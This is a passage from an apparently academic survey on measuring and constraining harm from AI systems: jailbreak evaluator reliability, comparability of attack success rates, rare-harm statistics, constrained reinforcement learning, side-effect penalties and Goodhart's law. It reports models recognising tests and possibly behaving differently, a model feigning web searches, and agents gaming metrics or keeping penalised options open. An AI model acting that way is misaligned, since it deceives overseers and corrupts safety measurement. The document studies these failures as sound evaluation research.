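| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

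The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two evaluators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For OpenAI Moderation, the calculation is as follows:

1. It disagreed with the annotator on 35 + 45 = 80 responses and agreed on the other 960, or 92.3%.
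2. The annotator called 4.6% of responses harmful, and OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6%. If the two had decided independently, they would have agreed on 0.046 × 0.056 + 0.954 × 0.944 = 90.3% of the responses.
3. Kappa is (0.923 − 0.903) ÷ (1 − 0.903) = 0.21.

Agreement of 92% is lower than the 95% that an evaluator would have reached by calling every response harmless. That evaluator's kappa would be 0. When harm is rare, raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether an evaluator can find it.

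All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator judged harmful.

### Where the evaluators disagree

Some disagreements between evaluators come from different ideas of harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues separate obeying the instruction from producing something that could cause harm. Searching for refusal phrases tests neither directly, since any response without one counts as a success. Under the annotator's rule, steps towards the goal were enough for weapons or hacking requests, even if they would not work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

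Other disagreements are plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation sees the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

The scoring cutoff also affects the success rate. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. For the same outputs and ratings, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

The choice of evaluator can change which model looks safer. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% vs. 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% vs. 3.5%). The human labels showed no clear difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, mostly misinformation, and nearly all the Llama-3 responses that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged were refusals. After correction for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI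 Moderation's difference remained statistically significant, so this is good evidence that one evaluator was misleading and weaker evidence that the two evaluators truly rank the models in opposite orders.

Large differences were more robust to the choice of evaluator. Every evaluator rated refusal-direction ablation more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator.

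The study's human labels come from one annotator, who wrote the criteria after a pilot round and could not check every factual claim. Another person might judge harm differently, so a kappa of 0.81 shows agreement with this annotator's view of harm. The experiment tested two older models and two attacks on English requests from one dataset, with hand labels for only one attack. The four GPT-4o prompts differed in several ways at once, so the table cannot show how much written criteria help. The review of 76 papers excluded preprints and industry reports.

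Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, test the evaluator on a small hand-labelled sample, publish the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and consider using more than one evaluator for comparisons.

Studies with more annotators show that how well a language model judges depends on the material. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two language models rated 80 samples of reasoning and answers, and the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues. They agreed on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. A good result on requests for weapons therefore doesn't show that the same judge is reliable on mental-health advice.

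### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. A comparison can support such a claim only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG. For GCG, they generated one response per request. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses per request, by sampling eight times under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

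1 − 0.99^392 = 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival with a new drug but three-year survival with the old one. They also tested how much repetition can achieve alone by sending the 160 requests discussed above, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge.

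A best-of-many rate is still a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but comparing it with a single-attempt rate is a mistake.

Accurate measurement fails when the judge makes different errors on different systems. The expected success rate is

reported rate = share of harmful responses caught × true rate + share of harmless responses flagged × (1 − true rate).

Suppose two systems both give harmful responses half the time. On system A, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet B looks much less safe. This can happen with real models. In one published test of an attack, a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and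 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Define what the rate is meant to measure, including the attacker's goals and resources.
- Compare only rates that count success in the same way.
- Check that complying with each request would really be harmful.
- Report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack, and correct for them if they differ.

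Their argument does not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because one harmful response proves that a system can produce it, whatever the rate.

### Comparing one safety test with another

Convergent and discriminant checks compare whole tests. Wang and colleagues ran the same 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. The models ranked differently on the three tests. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognized only 4% of the safe logs as safe.

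The tests cover different behaviour, so this disagreement does not make any of them invalid, but a buyer cannot use one in place of another. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well.

The best convergent evidence was a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjustment for general knowledge. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree, but the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Small samples can also mislead here. An apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the researchers had 18 models.

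In a discriminant check, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A higher R-Judge score may therefore partly reflect a more knowledgeable model.

### Predicting what happens later

Few studies compare a safety score with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did so for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and generated the next reply with the unreleased model. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real conversations.

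They compared this method with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

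One possible reason traditional tests predict poorly is that models can recognize them and may then behave differently. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 picked out at least 98.9% of the traditional ones and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

The study is evidence that the metric predicts misbehaviour, which is still a proxy for harm. The same grader produced the counts for both the prediction and the outcome, so a type of harm it overlooks would be missing from both. Checking against records of injuries or financial losses would avoid this problem, but those records also have gaps, such as crashes that fall below the reporting thresholds.

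### Rare harm and clean tests

A test with no harmful events does not show that the rate of harm is zero. If each run has a probability p of causing harm, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%, so the true rate may still be about 1%. The rule of three, 3 ÷ n, is a good approximation and gave the limits for the Tallinn crossing and the airline tasks.

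| Independent runs with no harm | The true rate may still be about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 520 (the size of AdvBench) | 1 in 174 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A tester needs 29,956 runs without a harmful event to show that the rate of such events is below 1 in 10,000, according to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If one harmful event occurs during testing, the number rises to about 47,000.

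The 95% means that, over many tests of this kind, the limit would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate lies below the limit in a particular case, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) explains for the same formula.

Kaur argues that clean tests are still useful for common harms. A system with a true rate of 1% would complete 520 independent trials without a harmful response only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against such a rate, but a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do so 59% of the time. Comparing two systems takes more data. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability requires about 3,700 prompts for each system.

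The calculation also assumes that the evaluator catches every harmful event. The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 harmful responses in Wan and colleagues' study. If an evaluator misses the same share, 300 apparently clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.8%. False alarms inflate the measured rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and roughly nine in ten alarms will be false.

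### What breaks the calculation

**Runs that are not independent** contain less information than their number suggests. Testers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. A standard correction is

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 runs, 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 300 ÷ 3.4 = 88. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 3.3%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

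When an expert tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, the whole sequence is a single trial of the expert's method. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different expert, or with one who has no memory of the first attempt.

**Stopping when the results look good** also invalidates the limit. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. A tester who runs ten batches of 300 has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and reporting only that batch would make the agent look safer than it is. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

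**Test tasks unlike real use** are harder to correct for, because more runs don't help. The limit applies only to the kind of task tested. The Tallinn robots made all 4,000 safe passes at one crossing, so those passes give no limit for a crossing with worse visibility.

Kaur compared the wording of two popular language-model benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

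For very rare harms, a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones can help more than a larger test. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of safe systems, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate these rates for a real team, a tester would have to try it on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the results of such trials.

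## Using a harm metric to train or limit an agent

A metric that passes these checks can rank agents, but to change how they behave, a designer has to put it into the agent's objective, the quantity that the agent learns to maximise. The table shows the three main ways to do this. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

| Method | What the agent maximises | What the designer must supply |
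|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Reward, while average cost stays within a budget | A list of unsafe events and a budget |
| Side-effect penalty | Reward − λ × change in what remains possible | A baseline, λ and often a set of other goals |
| Harm-penalised utility | Utility − λ × harm | A causal model, a default action and λ |

### Cost signals and budgets

The simplest way to discourage harm in reinforcement learning is to subtract points from the reward for each unsafe event, but it is hard to decide how many. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) points out that nobody can check before training whether the penalty is right. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on a first-person video game, tested four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.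 The balance between reward and measured harm varied widely, and tuning the weight by hand could not keep the agent within a given safety budget.

Ray and colleagues recommend a separate cost signal with a limit on its total. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, which is never negative. Its task is to

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d,

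where each sum runs over one episode (a single run of the task), E is the average over episodes, and d is the budget.

Keeping the two signals separate has practical advantages. A harm signal for striking a human makes sense whatever a robot is building, so a designer can reuse it for other tasks. A limit also suits requirements where reducing the harm signal past a certain point no longer makes the system meaningfully safer.

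Many training methods enforce the limit with a multiplier. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − d),

and λ rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls, though never below zero, while it is under.

Suppose a delivery robot has a busy route, which earns 30 points of reward and 50 of cost per trip, and a quiet one, which earns 20 and 10. The budget is 25. The busy route's extra 10 points of reward come with 40 extra points of cost, so the quiet route is better once λ exceeds 0.25. If λ changes by 0.004 for each point above or below the budget, training goes as follows:

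1. λ starts at 0 and the robot takes the busy route. The cost is 25 over budget, so λ rises by 0.1 per trip.
2. After three trips, λ is 0.3 and the robot switches to the quiet route.
3. The cost is now 15 under budget, so λ falls by 0.06 to 0.24, and the robot returns to the busy route.

In the long run, the robot takes the busy route on 37.5% of trips, which gives an average harm of exactly 25. The designer did not have to find the critical weight of 0.25. But the robot uses the whole budget, because it can earn more reward by causing more harm until it reaches the limit. The budget therefore has to be an amount of harm the designer is willing to accept.

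### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for testing such methods. A simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for every other step, so a light touch on a vase counts the same as a hard blow.

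Ray and colleagues compared several training algorithms on 18 of these tasks, using PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, as the reference. Adding a multiplier to PPO cut its excess cost, the amount by which it exceeded the cost limit, to 2.6% of the reference level, but also cut its reward to 24%. Another method, CPO, had 78% of the reference reward and 59% of the excess cost.

Cost over the whole of training was also lower with the multiplier, at about a quarter of the cost without it. This matters for a robot that learns in the real world, where early mistakes can break things or hurt people.

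Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the trade-off remains in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark. They trained agents on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a budget of 25 per episode. The table gives results for five of the eight algorithms. An algorithm "won" a task if it earned the highest reward among those that stayed within the budget.

| Algorithm | Within budget (of 24) | Won (of 24) |
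|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change behaviour | 20 | 6 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
| PPO with cost subtracted at a fixed weight | 12 | 1 |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |

The method that stayed within the budget most reliably seldom earned the most reward, and the method with the most wins exceeded the budget on seven of the 24.

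The ranking of methods also depends on settings unrelated to safety. On one pushing task, changing a general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Small differences between methods therefore give a buyer little reason to prefer one over another.

An agent can sometimes avoid harm with little loss of performance when there is a way around the danger. In one episode from Tomilin and colleagues, an agent that ignored cost drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with a cost limit avoided most of them and reached 31. Agents that had to learn from camera images did much worse, and on five of the eight tasks even the agent without a cost limit learned nothing useful.

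### Why an average budget can hide a disaster

A limit of 25 on average harm per episode allows an agent to cause no harm in 99 episodes and 2,500 units of harm in the hundredth. In a simulation with 1,000 steps, each scored 0 or 1 for harm, an episode's total can't exceed 1,000, but repair bills and injuries have no such ceiling.

The multiplier does not help because it responds only to the average, so it would be the same for this agent as for one that has a harm score of 25 in every episode. The table compares the two agents under four kinds of limit.

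| Limit | One episode in 100 costs 2,500 | Every episode costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 1%, passes | 0%, passes |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 25 | 250, fails | 25, passes |
| No cost in any episode | Fails | Fails |

The second limit counts bad episodes but not how bad they are. The third uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents a method for training under such a limit:

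CVaR_α(C) ≤ d,

where C is the cost of an episode and α is the share of episodes that counts as the tail. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, a tester averages the ten highest costs.

A CVaR limit still averages within the tail. An agent with a cost of 250 in one episode and zero in the other 99 would pass the third test, because its worst 10 episodes average 250 ÷ 10 = 25. Lowering α makes the limit sensitive to rarer disasters but requires more data. The worst 1% of 100 episodes is a single episode, and an agent that has a disaster once in 1,000 episodes would have none in those 100 about 90% of the time.

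Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a budget of 25 and found that the worst 10% averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations they report, the overall average was also over budget, so checking the average would have caught the problem. The exception was CPO on the easiest task, where the overall average was 19 but the worst 10% averaged 139. CPO also earned about a ninth of the reward of the best agents there. Each result comes from four or fewer training runs.

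The next experiments tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including some that limited the tail directly. On navigation tasks with many hazards, the reward fell almost to zero before the tail came within budget. On tasks where a simulated body had to move forward within a speed limit, agents could keep the tail within budget and still earn high reward. On the two tasks that had started with the worst tails, an ordinary multiplier with a lower budget during training was enough to bring the tail within budget.

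Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can slow down and still make progress, while a robot whose goal lies among hazards may have no good safe route. If they are right, a designer may control the tail better by changing the task or the surroundings than by choosing a more elaborate constraint.

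*SteinGate* (2026) applies a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, so that the designer can give more weight to the episodes with the highest cost. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on average cost but adds a penalty where several cost predictors disagree, because rare events leave little data to learn from.

The strictest option is a budget of zero, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses. An agent can often meet it by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the inaction trap. In its experiments, agents that received penalties but no reward for success stopped completing the task in every training run. It recommends pairing each penalty with credit for the correct behaviour and starting training with a few demonstrations of that behaviour.

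### Penalties for side effects

A cost signal covers only the events the designer listed. If the list leaves out broken vases, a robot may drive through a vase in its way. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover such omissions by discouraging any large, unnecessary change to the environment.

One of them is relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It compares the current state of the world with a baseline state, usually the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

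(1 ÷ N) × Σ max{0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)},

where the sum runs over all N possible states s, and R is how easily the agent could get from one state to another, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately). If half of all possible states include an intact vase, breaking the only vase puts them out of reach and gives a penalty of about 0.5. Moving the vase costs very little, because the robot can move it back.

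Ray and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which an agent is safe if it can always return to an earlier state. They object that this rule excludes good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, a robot that delivers a hot meal cannot restore the meal after somebody has eaten it, even though the meal was delivered to be eaten.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Alexander Turner and colleagues, considers goals instead of states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give it as

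R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

Here s is the current state, a is the action, a₀ is doing nothing and R is the ordinary reward. Each Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at some other goal if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The idea is that an action that changes many of the Qᵢ a lot probably also affects things people care about, even if nobody wrote them down.

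Suppose a robot can drive straight through a vase or go round it, and the designer has chosen three other goals: reaching the charger, reaching the loading dock and delivering the vase. The values below are illustrative and assume λ = 1.

| Action | Charger | Dock | Vase | Total change | Reward | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive straight on | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 7 ÷ 24 = 0.71 |
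| Drive round | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 2 ÷ 24 = 0.82 |

The robot drives round the vase, although its task reward does not depend on the vase. With λ below 0.48 it would break the vase, and with λ above 10.8 it would not move. Overman and Bayati note that the original method has no principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target. The penalty also applies to gains, such as getting closer to the charger. This helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to preserve or manipulate particular abilities, but it also penalizes helpful changes.

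### Faults of the baseline

The choice of baseline can create harmful incentives. Suppose a robot earns a reward for closing a tap that would have flooded a storeroom. If the penalty covers every difference from a world in which the robot never acted, the dry room counts as a side effect. The robot could then keep its reward and remove the penalty by reopening the tap and letting the room flood.

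Comparing the world with its starting state causes a different problem. If a worker moves some crates, the robot is penalized for a change it did not make, so it has a reason to block the worker. An inaction baseline avoids this, since the worker would have moved the crates even if the robot had done nothing.

The AUP formula compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment on. Once the storeroom is dry, the agent is penalized for opening the tap but not for leaving it closed. This baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot lets go of a trolley on a slope, its options hardly change, because it could still catch the trolley a moment later. After that, letting the trolley roll is the same as doing nothing, so the robot receives no penalty when the trolley hits somebody.

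*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the further objection that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. A robot parked on a wheelchair ramp can still drive away, so its options are intact, but the person in the wheelchair is stuck. The paper proposes putting the people affected first, so that the agent pursues its goal only by means acceptable to them. Like adding a partner's energy to an agent's drive, this requires the designer to represent those people explicitly.

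### Side effects of software agents

A software agent's surroundings have too many possible states to list, so a designer must first decide which changes count. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts with a list of outside components, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes the likely state of one of these, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't immediately reverse the change by itself within set limits of time and cost. Payments and sent emails count as side effects, but the agent's internal reasoning does not. This definition makes the idea usable, but it requires the list of components to be complete.

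Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during testing rather than training, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Other researchers limit the agent from outside while it runs. A guard called Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another, POLAR, blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Such a guard can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it doesn't change what the agent has learned.

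Overman and Bayati adapt the AUP penalty to language models by replacing the Q values with ratings from other models. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure in which players can lie, steal and betray others. Five copies of a smaller model rated each possible action for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The penalty was the total difference between these ratings and those for a baseline action. Since the game doesn't let players do nothing, the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. As with a cost multiplier, λ rose when the agent caused an avoidable violation and fell otherwise.

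| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could avoid about two-fifths of the violations without losing reward, but the stricter target reduced reward substantially. These averages come from ten runs of 100 steps in one game. The results also depend on how accurately a language model identified the violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, a weakness it shares with an average budget.

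### Harm-penalised utility

Cost limits and side-effect penalties both fail to distinguish the two treatments discussed earlier. Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without treatment. With a cost of 1 per death, both have an average cost of 0.2, and if survival is one of AUP's other goals, both change it by 0.3.

Richens and colleagues build this difference into the objective. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has 0.4 and 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. More generally, it will accept any increase in harm for an equal increase in benefit. The harm-penalised utility is

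V = U − λh,

where h is the harm that the counterfactual formula gives and λ is the agent's harm aversion. A unit of harm now outweighs a unit of benefit by a factor of 1 + λ. With λ = 1, treatment 1 keeps its advantage of 0.3 over no treatment and treatment 2 drops to 0.2. With λ above 3, the agent would rather treat nobody than use treatment 2.

### The investment assistant

In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. The table applies the harm formula to some of these options.

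| Option | Expected return | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $31 | $51 |

They compare three assistants:

- **The return-seeking assistant** maximises the expected return. It multiplies the investment by 20, so that a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000.
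- **The risk-averse assistant** maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance. When λ is small, it multiplies the investment, by 1.6 or more. When λ is above 0.003125, it cancels. It never makes the trade that adds $10.
- **The harm-averse assistant** maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. It multiplies by 20 when λ is below about 11.9, and otherwise adds $10. It never cancels.

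The risk-averse assistant's objective penalises the market's ups and downs whether or not the assistant caused them, so it rejects a free $10 because the trade leaves them in place. Cancelling removes them but costs Alice $20 on average. The harm-averse assistant counts only the losses that its own action adds.

But harm aversion does not necessarily make an assistant cautious. An assistant with λ = 10 gives a dollar of harm 11 times the weight of a dollar of benefit, yet it still multiplies Alice's investment by 20 because the expected benefit is 13 times the expected harm. Someone who could not afford to lose $2,000 would need a utility function that counts large losses at more than their dollar value.

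### The drug dose

Richens and colleagues also apply the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, based on clinical trials, of how symptoms improve with dose. The default is no drug, so a patient is harmed if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without it.

The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 milligrams a day. Lowering the dose enough to cut the expected harm by 90% reduces the effect by only 2%, and halving the harm reduces it by just 0.2%. Near 19.3 milligrams, small gains in effect therefore come with large proportional increases in harm. With λ = 100, the best dose is 17.3 milligrams.

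The 90% reduction in harm is small in absolute terms. With the model's published parameters, the 19.3 milligram dose improves the symptom score by about 10.4 points on average, and its expected harm is about 0.005 points. Cutting that harm by 90% therefore avoids less than 0.005 points and gives up about 0.2 points of improvement. The lower dose is worthwhile only if λ is about 45 or more. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate in medicine, where treatments should have a high ratio of benefit to harm, but the 90% figure alone does not show that the lower dose is better for patients.

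### What the theorems prove

Three theorems compare harm-penalised utility with other objectives. In these theorems, an action is strictly harmful if another available action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Such an action does needless harm, as treatment 2 does when treatment 1 is available.

Theorem 2 states that an agent maximising expected harm-penalised utility, with any λ above zero, never takes a strictly harmful action, meaning one for which another action has at least as much utility and less harm. The other action would have a higher value of U − λh, so the agent would choose it instead. The theorem excludes only needless harm, so an agent with a small λ may still cause harm in exchange for a slightly larger benefit.

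Theorem 3 states that the relation between actions and outcomes can always change so that maximising the user's utility permits a strictly harmful action. The theorem assumes that the user's utility depends enough on outcomes that, for the default action and at least one other, the best result of each is better than the worst result of the other. A patient who preferred any treatment to none, even if it killed them, would not meet this condition.

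Theorem 4 extends the result to every "factual" objective, meaning any score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Factual objectives include ordinary rewards, rewards minus a weighted cost, and rewards learned from human feedback. The theorem requires the default action and two other actions with overlapping utilities.

The reasoning behind theorem 4 resembles the earlier problem of inferring harm from a clinical trial. Suppose treatments A and B both raise survival from 50% to 80%. In one world, A kills nobody who would have lived without treatment, and B kills ten such patients in every 100 treated. In another, A kills 20 and B kills ten. The survival records are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective ranks the treatments the same in both. Favouring A causes needless harm in the second world, and favouring B causes it in the first. Ranking them equally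 permits the more harmful treatment in both. Retraining on new records does not help, because those would also be the same in both worlds.

The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is likely. Its proof also restricts the agent's choice so that it cannot always take the default. An agent that always took the default would be useless, although it would never be strictly harmful, because the harm of the default is zero by definition.

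### What the guarantee depends on

To calculate h, the agent needs a causal model of how its actions affect each person. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that designers are unlikely to have an accurate one in complex settings. They also assume that no hidden factors affect both the action and the outcome. They suggest that neural networks could learn approximate models, and cite early work on medical images and robot navigation.

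Without a causal model, a designer can use the upper limit described earlier, which is 20% for both treatments. This keeps the ratio of harm to benefit within the chosen limit, but it can make the agent far too cautious. With λ = 2, the advantage of either treatment over no treatment becomes 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the agent would withhold even the harmless treatment 1.

The designer must also choose the default. If Alice's default were to cancel, leaving her investment alone would have an expected harm of $31, its expected shortfall from $80. An analyst can state which default they used and try another, but a trained agent acts on a single default, and the people it affects may not know what it is.

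Finally, the guarantee covers only harm as the utility function defines it. The symptom score for aripiprazole leaves out side effects such as restlessness, so a dose that is nearly harmless by this measure could still make a patient miserable. A cost signal that omits a hazard can also miss harm, as can a side-effect penalty based only on the agent's options, and an agent trained to earn reward may learn to do so in ways that cause the harm these measures miss.

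## How harm metrics are gamed and misread

Gaming a metric means lowering the measured harm without lowering the harm itself. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a training process that keeps whatever scores best will also keep whatever exploits a fault in the score. Misreading a metric means drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct number. For example, one "harm score" for software agents rises as harm falls, so a hurried reader will take a high score to mean more harm.

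### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

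*Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and the table applies them to a delivery robot.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric and the harm are imperfectly correlated, so the best score is partly luck | The software version with the fewest bumps in testing does worse in service |
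| Extremal | The metric tracks harm in the usual range but not at the extremes | Driving slowly prevents injuries, until the robot is so slow that the lights change while it is still on the crossing |
| Causal | The metric and the harm go together, but changing one does not change the other | Hard braking is common at dangerous junctions, but forbidding it does not make the junctions safer |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal manipulates the metric | A contractor whose bonus depends on incident-free trips stops logging small bumps |

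The regressional variant is the easiest to correct. Suppose 20 versions of the robot's software all bump into something on 2% of trips, and each makes 100 test trips. There is a 94% chance that at least one finishes without a bump. A designer who picks that version should expect two bumps in the next 100 trips, and a second round of testing would probably reveal them.

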